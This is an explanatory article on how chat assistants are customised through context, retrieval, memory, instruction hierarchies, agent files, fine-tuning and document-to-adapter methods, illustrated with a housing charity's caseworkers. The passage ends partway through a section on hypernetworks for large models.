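# AI assistants customised with users' documents, and the line between training and deployment

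## How a chat assistant is trained, released and given a user's documents

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude consists of a language model, a program that produces text, and the software around it. One company, the developer, trains the model and releases it to millions of people at once. Those users then add their own material, such as a contract, a folder of lecture notes or a company's procedures, and sometimes a whole mailbox. Customisation is any lasting change this makes to how the assistant behaves for one user or organisation.

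Developers and some government institutes test models before release. They check whether a model tells the truth, what it refuses to do and what harm it could help with. None of these testers has seen the lecture notes or the mailbox. How much that matters depends on what the added material changes in the assistant.

Suppose a manager at a charity that advises tenants in trouble with their landlords loads the staff handbook and several years of case notes into an assistant that all the caseworkers share. Previously, the assistant answered questions about rent arrears with sound general advice. Now its answer follows the charity's own procedure, names the right form and mentions that the tenant in question agreed a payment plan in March.

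### Weights, tokens and context

A language model is a very long calculation. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The model combines these numbers with billions of others, called weights, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

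Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point the model predicts the next token, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and computer code. It is not yet a good assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

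Post-training turns a pre-trained model into one that answers users. The developer trains the model further on example conversations, and then usually by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, people or programs grade them, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of what users think of as an assistant's character, including its manners and refusals, comes from this stage. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of one of its current models, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as people intend.

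The context is all the text a model is given when it produces an answer. It holds the developer's standing instructions, any instructions from whoever set the assistant up, passages from documents, stored notes about the user, the conversation so far and the latest question. Every model has a limit on how much context it can take in. For GPT-6.2 Sol, now the everyday model in ChatGPT, the limit is more than a million tokens, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT se renueva* (2026), or about 750,000 English words by the usual rule of thumb. A staff handbook fits easily within that limit, but ten years of case notes may not. When documents don't fit, the software searches them and adds only the passages that look relevant, which is called retrieval.

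The weights and the context determine what the model writes, apart from chance in picking each token. The model keeps nothing from one answer to the next, so even within a conversation the software supplies the earlier exchange again with each new message. When an assistant "remembers" a user's name, its software has stored the name and put it back into the context.

### Train, freeze, test, release

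*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual life of a model as "Train → Freeze → Evaluate → Deploy". To freeze a model, the developer stops adjusting its weights and saves them. Testers then examine this fixed version, and the developer releases it to users. When users talk to the model, it runs the same calculation as in training but without the step that adjusts the weights, so the weights stay the same however many users correct it.

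Developers still update models after release. They collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it in place of the old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that these updates come in separate, controlled phases, so a test result stays valid until the next update. This depends on the released model being the same as the tested one.

Outsiders can hardly check that account, because developers disclose little about how often they update the weights behind a product, as the Initiative concedes. The account also describes every interaction as starting fresh, which is true of the weights but no longer true of most products. ChatGPT, for example, can carry facts about a user from one month to the next. The Initiative answers that recalling a name or reading an uploaded file involves looking something up in the context, which leaves the weights unchanged. That is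 correct, but it also means that an assistant with frozen weights can change a great deal from its user's point of view.

### How documents reach the assistant

The simplest way to give an assistant a document is to attach it to a single chat. The software puts all or part of the text into that conversation's context. A caseworker who attaches a tenancy agreement on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday will usually have to attach it again, so this hardly counts as customisation.

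A project folder lasts longer. In ChatGPT, a project holds files, written instructions and the chats people start inside it, all of which the assistant can use. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* gives limits of 5 files on the free plan, 25 on the cheaper paid plans, and 40 on the most expensive personal plan and on plans for organisations. An owner can share a project with colleagues, up to 100 people in a company's workspace, and can let some of them change the files while others only chat. In a shared project, ChatGPT can't use what it remembers about each member from elsewhere, but one member's chat can inform the answer another gets. A user can also save an answer the model wrote as a new source, which later chats may then use like an uploaded file. OpenAI provides no list of what a project has retained from its chats.

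A custom assistant stays as its builder left it. The builder writes the instructions, uploads reference files and selects tools such as web search, and other people then use the result. OpenAI's version, the custom GPT, does not use saved memories or previous conversations, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, so each chat begins from the same instructions and files.

With a connected account, the user links a mailbox or a drive and the software searches it for whatever seems relevant to the question, so nobody selects the documents beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the assistant may use what it finds in Gmail, Slack or Google Drive as context, and may also retain relevant details for later if memory is on. Google's equivalent, Personal Intelligence, links its Gemini assistant to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*,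 Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice-president in charge of the Gemini app, describes needing his number plate while queuing at a tyre shop, and Gemini finding it in one of his photographs. He also warns that Gemini may see hundreds of pictures taken at a golf course and wrongly conclude that a man loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays.

Personal agents also use notes they have written themselves, which the user may never have read. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a question, an agent can start work on a schedule or in response to an event such as an incoming email. It can also act in other programs, and it needs to keep a record during long tasks. The Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts* reports that an agent called Instinct keeps running notes from its conversations so that a user's preferences carry over. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's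 coding agent, has a similar experimental feature that lets it keep notes when its work outgrows one context window and search the earlier windows.

### From custom GPTs to personal agents

Nearly all of this is less than four years old. In July 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT users save a few standing preferences, but heavy users wanted more. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (6 November 2023), they were keeping lists of carefully written prompts and copying them into ChatGPT by hand, and a custom GPT would now do that for them. Making one took no programming. A company could keep one for its own staff, as early customers Amgen, Bain and Square did.

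The programmer Simon Willison tried GPTs within days of their release. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) recalled his first impression that they were "ChatGPT in a trench coat", the ordinary GPT-4 model with some prompts already written. GPTs did use the same weights as the ordinary model, but he was starting to think that the combination of features could add up to more.

Chat assistants next gained memory. In April 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a list of saved facts about each user, and a year later it let ChatGPT use past chats. According to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that tracks such releases, since June 2026 a background process has compiled ChatGPT's memory from many conversations without the user having to ask. Google launched Personal Intelligence on 14 January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. It was available only on personal accounts and was off until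 the user switched it on.

The Hindustan Times traces agents back to Lindy in early 2024 and Manus in early 2025, followed by OpenClaw in November 2025. Google announced Gemini Spark in May 2026. It runs on Google's computers, so it can keep working in Gmail and Docs after the user shuts the laptop. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) says it can also learn new skills, such as watching the inbox for messages from a child's school and sending both parents a daily digest. Meta launched Muse on 8 September. OpenAI followed on 29 September with "dots", always-on assistants that it extended this week to its Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they "learn what matters to you". "Learn" is ambiguous here, because companies use it both for training that alters weights and for software that saves notes.

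OpenAI has set 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. Organisations with an approved deferral and workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security scheme for cloud services, have until 11 February 2027. People with personal accounts can no longer create a GPT, and affected Enterprise customers lost the option on 26 October. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reported in mid-November that a notice to users gives the same December date and offers projects and plugins as replacements.

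A plugin separates the parts that a GPT kept in one package. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) illustrates the business case with a company that has a hundred GPTs, all connected to the same customer database. With plugins, the database connection is one component and each procedure is another (a "skill", meaning saved instructions for a kind of task), and ChatGPT fetches them as needed. A GPT's instructions and files can be transferred, but the notice warns that the plugin may behave differently and advises creators to test it on their usual tasks. A GPT's instructions applied from the first message, whereas ChatGPT loads an installed plugin when it seems relevant to the request or when the user names it, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. One likely reason for the different behaviour is therefore that the same instructions may enter the context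 later, or not at all.

### What the charity changed

Suppose the housing charity uses a shared project. A caseworker types that a tenant has received a notice to leave and asks what to do first. Before the model replies, the software assembles the context in order: OpenAI's standing instructions, the charity's instructions ("follow the handbook, and never promise a tenant an outcome"), the handbook's passage on notices, perhaps an entry from this tenant's file, and finally the question. The model uses all of this text to generate its answer. If the caseworker asks the same thing in an ordinary chat, the context doesn't include the handbook or the file, so the answer is general.

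So the charity changed the text that the model reads. It did not change the weights. The numbers that produce an answer for its caseworkers are the same ones that are helping a student somewhere else revise chemistry. To alter them somebody would have to train the model, for instance by adding a small set of extra weights known as an adapter, and uploading a handbook does nothing of the kind. (By default OpenAI does not use the contents of business workspaces for training later on, either.)

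The charity can therefore undo much of what it did. If the manager deletes the handbook, the software can no longer take passages from it. But old chats that quoted the handbook stay in the project, as do any answers that someone saved as sources, and new chats can draw on both until somebody deletes them too.

OpenAI occasionally changes the weights behind the charity's project by replacing the model. When it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT this year, it moved existing conversations and projects to newer ones by default. GPT-6.2 is due to replace GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT on 23 December. A charity that has been using GPT-5.6 will then have the same handbook, case notes and instructions, but a different model will work from them. Some users already complain that the GPT-6 models summarise too much, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms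 retirement date*. Those complaints are Reddit posts, and nobody has measured the effect on case notes. But a tenant could miss the chance to contest an eviction if a summary leaves out the date on the notice, so the charity would do well to test the new model on a few old cases first.

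## Customising an assistant through what it reads

The housing charity's case notes won't all fit in the context, so software has to select what to include. A poor selection alone can lead to a caseworker getting a wrong answer.

### How retrieval works

Retrieval begins when someone uploads a file, before anyone asks a question. The software splits the file into passages, often of a few hundred words each, and runs each passage through an embedding model, a separate neural network that turns text into a vector, or list of numbers, often a thousand or more. The model is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so the vector for "behind with the rent" is close to the one for "arrears" although they share no words. The software stores each vector with its passage.

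When a caseworker asks a question, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too. The software compares this vector with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software copies only the closest passages of the handbook into the context with the question, and the language model generates an answer from them.

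An example with only two numbers per vector shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a caseworker types, "A tenant has had a notice to leave. How soon do we need to see her?", and the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6). Every vector here has length 1, so the cosine of two vectors is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

| Handbook passage | Vector | Similarity to the question |
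|---|---|---|
| A: "Log every notice to leave on the day it arrives." | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| B: "After a notice to leave, see the tenant within ten working days." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| C: "If the court has already listed a hearing, phone the duty solicitor the same day." | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

If the software allows two passages, it selects B and A and leaves out C. The assistant replies that the charity has ten working days, and it can quote the handbook in support. But this tenant has a hearing on Thursday. Nothing in the context indicates that the rule has an exception, so the assistant gives no warning. A stronger language model might ask about a hearing, but it still wouldn't have the charity's instructions for handling one.

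Passage C scored badly because it is about courts and solicitors, while the question is about a notice and an appointment. Exceptions are often worded differently from the rules they modify. Retrieving a third passage would fix this case, and so would splitting the handbook so that B and C stay together. Another fix is to search in several ways at once. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory system for agents that combines vector search with searches by keyword, date and links between stored facts. The system returns as many of the best results as fit within a set number of tokens. With a stored link between B and C, the search would have returned the exception too.

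*Recall What Is Missing* (2026) focuses on the last step, in which the software may select only a fixed number of entries from a pool of candidates. The aim is to choose entries that work well together. A closely resembles the question, but it was a poor choice by that standard because it has nothing to do with how soon to see the tenant.

### Loading whole files

The software could also put the entire handbook, including the exception, into the context. A hundred pages come to perhaps 50,000 tokens, a small part of what GPT-6.2 Sol accepts. But models use long texts less reliably than short ones.

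Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Models' average scores over the whole range were, on average, 24.3% lower than their scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. When models had to find eight linked items scattered through a text, GPT-5.2 fell from 88 to 47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85 to 50, but GPT-5.2 scored 98 over the full range at learning a task from examples in the text. The drop also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5% overall, while one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5%.

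Newer models still have the problem. *LEAPS* (October 2026) covers 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. Performance worsened with length on pattern learning and on state tracking, which means following something that changes through a text, such as a tenant's debt over two years of paid and missed rent. The difficulty of the task also matters. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), leading models did well on several easier tasks at around 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed as the researchers made the tasks harder. None of these tests covers the GPT-6 models, which may do better.

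A handbook of 50,000 tokens is well below the lengths that caused the worst losses, so loading it whole is probably safer. The case notes need retrieval. In a ChatGPT project, the software chooses between loading and retrieval, but the manager can still edit the handbook. If the exception about hearings is in the same sentence as the ten-day rule, the model will probably receive them together with either method.

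### Standing instructions and conflicts

Standing instructions are in the context of every conversation, so they don't depend on a search. The charity's instructions are "follow the handbook, and never promise a tenant an outcome", and they will eventually conflict with something else in the context. Researchers call the ranking that should settle such conflicts an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines it by which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict.

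OpenAI publishes its ranking of instructions in the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the one with higher authority when instructions conflict. OpenAI's own rules rank first, then those of the builder (whom OpenAI calls the developer), then those of the user.

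Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, so no builder or user can authorise help with making a bomb. Others are defaults, which hold until somebody changes them, so a user who asks for a comic roasting should generally get one despite the default against abuse. A default about tone can shift with the mood of a conversation, but overriding one about truthfulness takes an explicit instruction. In the Spec's April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) stated that the model should default to doing nothing when two top-level principles conflict.

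Documents rank at the bottom. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the 2024 version, quotes a rule that instructions inside file attachments are, by default, information and not orders to follow. The order in 2025, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was platform, developer, user, guideline and then untrusted text. So the handbook's "phone the duty solicitor" has no authority of its own. It matters because the charity's standing instruction tells the model to follow the handbook. (The same rule is meant to protect users from files with hidden instructions.)

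If an old page of the handbook recommends assuring tenants that they will keep their homes, the standing instruction against promises should override it. In an assistant that the charity has built for its caseworkers, the instruction should also override a caseworker's request for a letter making that promise. But the ranking can't settle a disagreement between the 2023 handbook and the 2026 one, since both are documents. The model has to work out which is current, and this may be hard if the retrieved passages carry no dates, so the manager should delete the old handbook.

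Models don't always follow the ranking. OpenAI says its released models do not yet fully match the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the document and can never cover every situation. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between standing instructions and a user's request. Some models favoured the standing instructions, some favoured the user, and others treated instructions the same regardless of source. The conflicts were about formatting, wording and style, which a program can check, so the results may not apply to more serious matters such as safety.

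More levels of instruction make the task harder. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of ten leading models with many ranks of instruction, in which the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 42.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, although its reported score on ordinary two-level tests was above 99%. A caseworker's question under one set of charity instructions resembles the two-level test, while an agent that combines a company's rules, several plugins, its own notes and a stream of email looks more like the harder one.

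### Memory as writing and reading

Memory puts text into the context that nobody uploaded. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe it with two equations, one for writing and one for reading:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store of memories before a conversation. U is the user's input, which is a question and any attached document. W is the writer, which takes U and M and produces new memories, or none. The sign ∪ means "combined with", so M′ is M plus whatever W has added. In a later session the user supplies a new input, U′. R is the reader, which selects memories from M′ that are relevant to U′. G is the language model, which generates the answer, y, from U′ and the selected memories.

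For example, a caseworker might attach a letter in March and mention that the tenant of Flat 4 will pay £40 a month towards her arrears. The assistant stores a one-line note about the £40. When a colleague asks in June for a letter to the landlord of Flat 4, the assistant retrieves the note into its context and mentions the payment plan in the letter. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) stresses that this process does not change the model's weights.

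Taken literally, the union sign means the store can only grow. If the payment plan collapses in May, the store holds one note that the tenant pays £40 a month and another that she has stopped, and R may select the wrong one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats merging duplicates, resolving contradictions and deleting entries as part of writing to memory well. Otherwise, one bad entry can affect many later steps, because it influences the agent's decisions, which determine what the agent stores next.

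In some products, the assistant's own model saves memories by calling a tool during the conversation. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues describe ChatGPT this way. In others, a separate program processes the conversation and selects what to save. Mem0, a commercial memory product, does this, and ChatGPT's background process is similar. A separate program reduces the work done by the assistant's model, but it may run after the reply, too late for a check during the conversation to catch a mistaken or hostile memory.

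Writing a useful note is hard. The forum post *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model has to predict what a fresh session will lack, which requires distinguishing facts that came from its context from facts already in its weights. It must then state each fact in as few words as possible for a reader that has seen none of the conversation. Much of what is worth storing is also guesswork. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), separates explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which software infers from behaviour. Woodward's supposed love of golf was one such inference.

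### The text files that agents keep

Some personal agents keep their instructions and memories in ordinary text files that the owner can open and edit. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, keeps these files in a folder. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and USER.md describes the owner's stable preferences. The software loads all three at the start of every session.

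The agent keeps its notes in separate files. It writes a log for each day, and the documentation recommends reading today's and yesterday's when a session starts. Lasting facts and decisions go into MEMORY.md, which should load only in the owner's private session, never in a group chat. Older logs stay on disk, where the agent can search them. OpenClaw loads short files whole and retrieves from long ones, much as the charity might with its handbook and case notes.

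The files have size limits that an owner could easily miss. By default, OpenClaw truncates files longer than 20,000 characters, roughly 3,500 English words, and allows 60,000 characters for the main files together. USER.md has its own limit of 4,000 characters. If an owner keeps adding rules to AGENTS.md, some may eventually never reach the model. Some changes also take effect only after a delay. In Hermes Agent, a similar program, a newly saved memory joins the standing instructions only from the next session, according to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*. Changes to SOUL.md also need a restart, so an owner who edits that file to stop some behaviour won't see a difference straight away.

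The journalist Mithun MK (2026), in *Your AI agent will run your errands*, describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru, Danny John Kurian, whose OpenClaw agent summarises his Gmail and vacuums chosen rooms of his home. A model's refusals come largely from post-training, so MK overstates the case in writing that an agent without a file such as soul.md will follow just about any instruction. The claim also credits the file with too much, because the file is more text in the context and the model may fail to follow it. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the notes on tools in AGENTS.md are likewise only guidance and do not control which tools the agent has. Somebody who never wants an agent to delete email should therefore withhold its permission to do so.

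### How well models use what they have stored

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of giving a model the same personal history. The study used 200 artificial users built from anonymised records of real social-media activity, each with about 400,000 tokens of history. GPT-5.5 worked from the full history, from a short profile it had written itself, or from memories that Mem0 retrieved. Scores are out of 100.

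| Test of GPT-5.5 | Full history | Own written profile | Mem0 retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 417,200 | 5,300 | 3,600 |
| Overall score | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| Personalised chat answers | 46.6 | 57.7 | 53.7 |
| Finding an item the user vaguely recalls | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 |
| Coping with preferences that have expired | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 |
| Keeping personal details out of general questions | 85.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |

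The written profile was about an eightieth of the length and lowered the overall score by only four points. It improved ordinary personalised answers, but GPT-5.5 could hardly ever find a half-remembered post with it, because the profile had no room for individual posts. A caseworker looking for the exact wording of a letter from last spring would still need the letter.

Mem0 handled old information poorly, and in about half of the tests of expired preferences, its answer relied on one that no longer applied. A user's cruise plans still closely match a question about holidays long after the cruise, and similarity search doesn't account for that unless someone adds dates to it. More storage helped less than one might expect. When Jiang and colleagues quadrupled the maximum length of the profile, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the share of facts that survived in it rose from 63% to 91%. But GPT-5.5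 was still less accurate on matters from the middle of a user's history than on recent ones or very old ones, which later activity had often repeated.

Whether a written profile makes a model more discreet depends on the model. One test required a helpful answer that didn't bring up a sensitive event in the user's life. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38.0 with the full history and 60.2 with a profile, while GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both, 64.2 with the history and 63.1 with the profile. A company that changes the model behind an assistant can't assume the same profile will have the same effect.

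A stored fact can also be true and current but irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes Sichuan food. This preference has no bearing on a question about the weather, though it might help with ordering dinner. If the user is vegetarian, the assistant has to take that into account when ordering.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models use remembered facts where they don't belong. The researchers gave 18 models 200 questions, each with a handful of stored memories from unrelated parts of a user's life. The median model used a memory inappropriately in 53% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 4%, and a version of Qwen3 in 91%. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the researchers used a search program to find combinations likely to cause failures and counted a case as failed if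 any one of three answers went wrong. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of the original, so the failures depended on which memories accompanied which question.

A model can also avoid using irrelevant memories by neglecting memories in general. GPT-4o misused memories in only 13% of cases, but on a separate set of questions that required them, it failed to use them fully 53% of the time. Filtering involves the same trade-off. When Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum cosine similarity for a memory to enter the context from 0 to 0.6, inappropriate use fell from 50% to 0%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the memories gave a better balance, cutting inappropriate use from 50% to 31% while failures to use helpful ones rose from 19% to 27%. Even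 that might not suit the charity, because a missing note about Thursday's hearing could lead to the tenant losing her home, while a stray mention of someone's payment plan wastes a caseworker's time.

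## Customising an assistant by changing its weights

A model's weights hold what it learned in training, so if they already include the handbook's exception about court hearings, the assistant doesn't need to find it by searching. Companies have long added their own material to the weights by training a model further on their files. In 2026, researchers built networks that read a document and produce extra weights for it within a second, though these are still experimental. Meanwhile, the company behind Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, used its customers' reactions to retrain a model several times a day.

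### Fine-tuning on an organisation's files

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of text. The charity can't do this inside a ChatGPT project. It would need a model whose weights it can download, or a developer that offers fine-tuning as a service.

The simplest way is to train the model on the handbook's text using the same method as in pretraining. This makes the model better at continuing the handbook, which is of limited use to a caseworker with a question. Organisations therefore usually train on questions paired with good answers, which somebody has to write, or check if another model wrote them.

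A single handbook may not yield enough training examples. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues warn in *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) that fine-tuning on scarce data risks overfitting, where the model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on anything else. An overfitted model might answer "How soon must we see a tenant after a notice to leave?" correctly and fail on "Her landlord wants her out, when do I book her in?" The charity also has to repeat the training when the facts change. If it shortens its deadline from ten working days to seven, the manager of a ChatGPT project edits one line. With a fine-tuned model, she needs new examples and another training run, and until then the model still tends to answer ten.

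Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on the handbook changes the same weights that the model uses for French, arithmetic and refusing requests. Because training measures success only on the handbook examples, it doesn't penalise changes that make the model's French worse. Trainers can limit the damage by mixing in examples of older tasks or by changing fewer weights.

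Fine-tuning can be a huge undertaking. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Cursor, only about a quarter of the computing used to make Composer 2 went into that base model. A housing charity would spend far less on fine-tuning, but would still have to store and run its own complete copy of a model.

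### Adapters

An adapter avoids the extra copy. Most of a model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, often 8 or 16. Training adjusts only B and A. (Most versions also multiply BA by a scaling factor.)

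Suppose W has three rows and three columns, and r is 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1), then BA has the rows (3, 0, 1), (6, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 0). These six numbers determine the change to all nine weights. But every row of the change is a multiple of A, so a low-rank adapter can make only some of the changes that full fine-tuning could.

In a real model the saving is much greater. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. One of its matrices has 9,728 rows and 2,560 columns, or 24,903,680 weights. At rank 16, B has 9,728 × 16 = 155,648 numbers and A has 16 × 2,560 = 40,960. Together they have 196,608, less than 1% of the original. The adapter covers three matrices of this size in each of the model's 36 layers, so it has 196,608 × 3 × 36 = 21,233,664 numbers. At two bytes per number, the adapter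 takes up about 42 megabytes and the full model about 8 gigabytes.

A company that hosts models can therefore keep one copy in memory and add each customer's adapter when a request arrives. Zhong and colleagues needed 0.9 milliseconds to load a stored adapter, and ran 32 requests with 32 different adapters in a single batch. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the charity could easily undo this kind of customisation. But it could not correct an individual rule, such as the one about notices, because nobody can find that rule within the adapter. While the adapter is loaded, it also affects every answer, including answers to questions that have nothing to do with housing.

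### Context distillation

A model usually answers well with the right page in its context. Context distillation uses those answers as training material, so that the model will later give them without the page. Charakorn and colleagues write the aim as

minimise KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) )

Here c is the document, x is a question, y is an answer, and θ and θ′ are the original and new weights. The first p is the probability the original model assigns to an answer when the document is in its context, and the second is the probability the retrained model assigns to the same answer from the question alone. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match.

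Suppose the answer so far is "See the tenant within", and only two next tokens are possible. With the handbook in context, the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.9 and "five" 0.1. Without it, the model gives "ten" 0.2 and "five" 0.8, perhaps because five days is the more common rule elsewhere. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training changes the probabilities without the handbook to 0.8 for "ten" and 0.2 for "five", the divergence falls to about 0.04. Ordinary fine-tuning would use only the token in the example answer, whereas distillation uses the probability the model gave to each possible token with the handbook in context.

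Nobody knows in advance what the caseworkers will ask, so another model writes a range of questions about the document. The original model answers each question with the document in its context. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, or just an adapter, so that its answers without the document become closer to the ones it gave with the document.

Distillation is slow. Charakorn and colleagues tried it on 100 passages from SQuAD, a standard test with questions about short Wikipedia extracts. With 20 generated questions per passage, distillation took 129 seconds and the model reached 51% of the score it had with the passage in context. With 100 questions, it took more than ten minutes and the model reached 65%. Training on the test question itself brought the figure to 99%, so most of the shortfall came from not having trained on the right question.

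Cursor has used the same principle in a product, although to train general behaviour rather than to teach the model documents. Its model Composer sometimes tried to use a tool that didn't exist. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the training software inserted a hint about which tools were available at that point in the context, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then adjusted the weights so that the model gave similar probabilities without the hint. Cursor calls this targeted textual feedback, but it is in effect context distillation with a hint in place of a document.

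### Doc-to-LoRA

Ten minutes of training per short passage is too slow for someone who has just uploaded a file. Doc-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI published in February 2026, does nearly all of that work in advance. They train a second network, called a hypernetwork because its output is weights for another network. After being trained once on millions of passages, the hypernetwork can generate an adapter for a new document by processing its text.

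The base model first processes the document with its weights frozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The hypernetwork uses each layer's activations to calculate the matrices A and B for that layer, at rank 8. The software divides a long document into chunks, makes a set of matrices for each and joins the sets, so a document in four chunks gets an adapter of rank 32. The base model can then answer questions with the adapter loaded and nothing from the document in its context.

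Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million passages, most of them from educational web pages, with questions about each. They used the context distillation objective, averaged over all the passages, but training changed only the hypernetwork, not the base model. This took about five days on eight high-end processors, and each new base model needs its own hypernetwork. Once the hypernetwork is trained, converting the charity's handbook would involve no training in the usual sense, although it would change the weights that produce the answers.

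The main experiments used a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, far smaller than the models in commercial assistants. On SQuAD, which scores an answer by how many words it shares with the correct one, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it had with the text in its context. Making the adapter took less than a second.

On longer documents, of up to 32,000 tokens, the adapted model kept about 86% of its in-context score on one test, but only about half on two others. With a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral, neither Doc-to-LoRA nor context distillation did much better on long documents than giving the model no document at all, a result that Charakorn and colleagues don't explain.

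The method saves a lot of memory. A model that reads a long text has to keep intermediate results for every token while it answers. For a text of 128,000 tokens, this took more than 12 gigabytes, compared with less than 50 megabytes with an adapter. These figures come from an artificial test in which the researchers hid one four-digit number in filler text and used a simplified hypernetwork trained for the purpose. Recall was nearly perfect only up to about 40,000 tokens. The base model was built for 8,000, so it couldn't find the number at 128,000 either. Remembering one number is also much easier for an adapter than remembering a handbook.

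Charakorn and colleagues also checked whether the adapters damaged the model's other knowledge. They gave the hypernetwork a document containing only the sentence "You are a useful assistant", then asked SQuAD questions without the passages. The base model scored 0.201 out of 1 with that sentence in its context, but 0.096 with an adapter made from it. An adapter made from a long book chapter also lowered the score, from 0.175 to 0.126. Ordinary context distillation did not lower the score in either case. The hypernetwork had been trained only on questions about the document it was given, and the researchers suspect that its adapters push the model to treat every question as if it were about the document. They propose adding unrelated questions to the training.

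### Larger models and harder tests

Two papers from October 2026 extend the idea in different ways. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) apply it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, twenty times as many as the largest model in earlier work of this kind. Training a hypernetwork directly on such a large model takes a lot of computation, so they first trained it on five small models with 1 to 3 billion weights. Most of the hypernetwork is the same for every base model, with thin layers at each end to fit a particular one. They then replaced those layers and finished the training on DeepSeek, which took roughly three days on 64 processors. In a small trial with very short documents, a hypernetwork that started on small models passed 90% accuracy, while one that started on DeepSeek stayed below 75% after the same number of steps.

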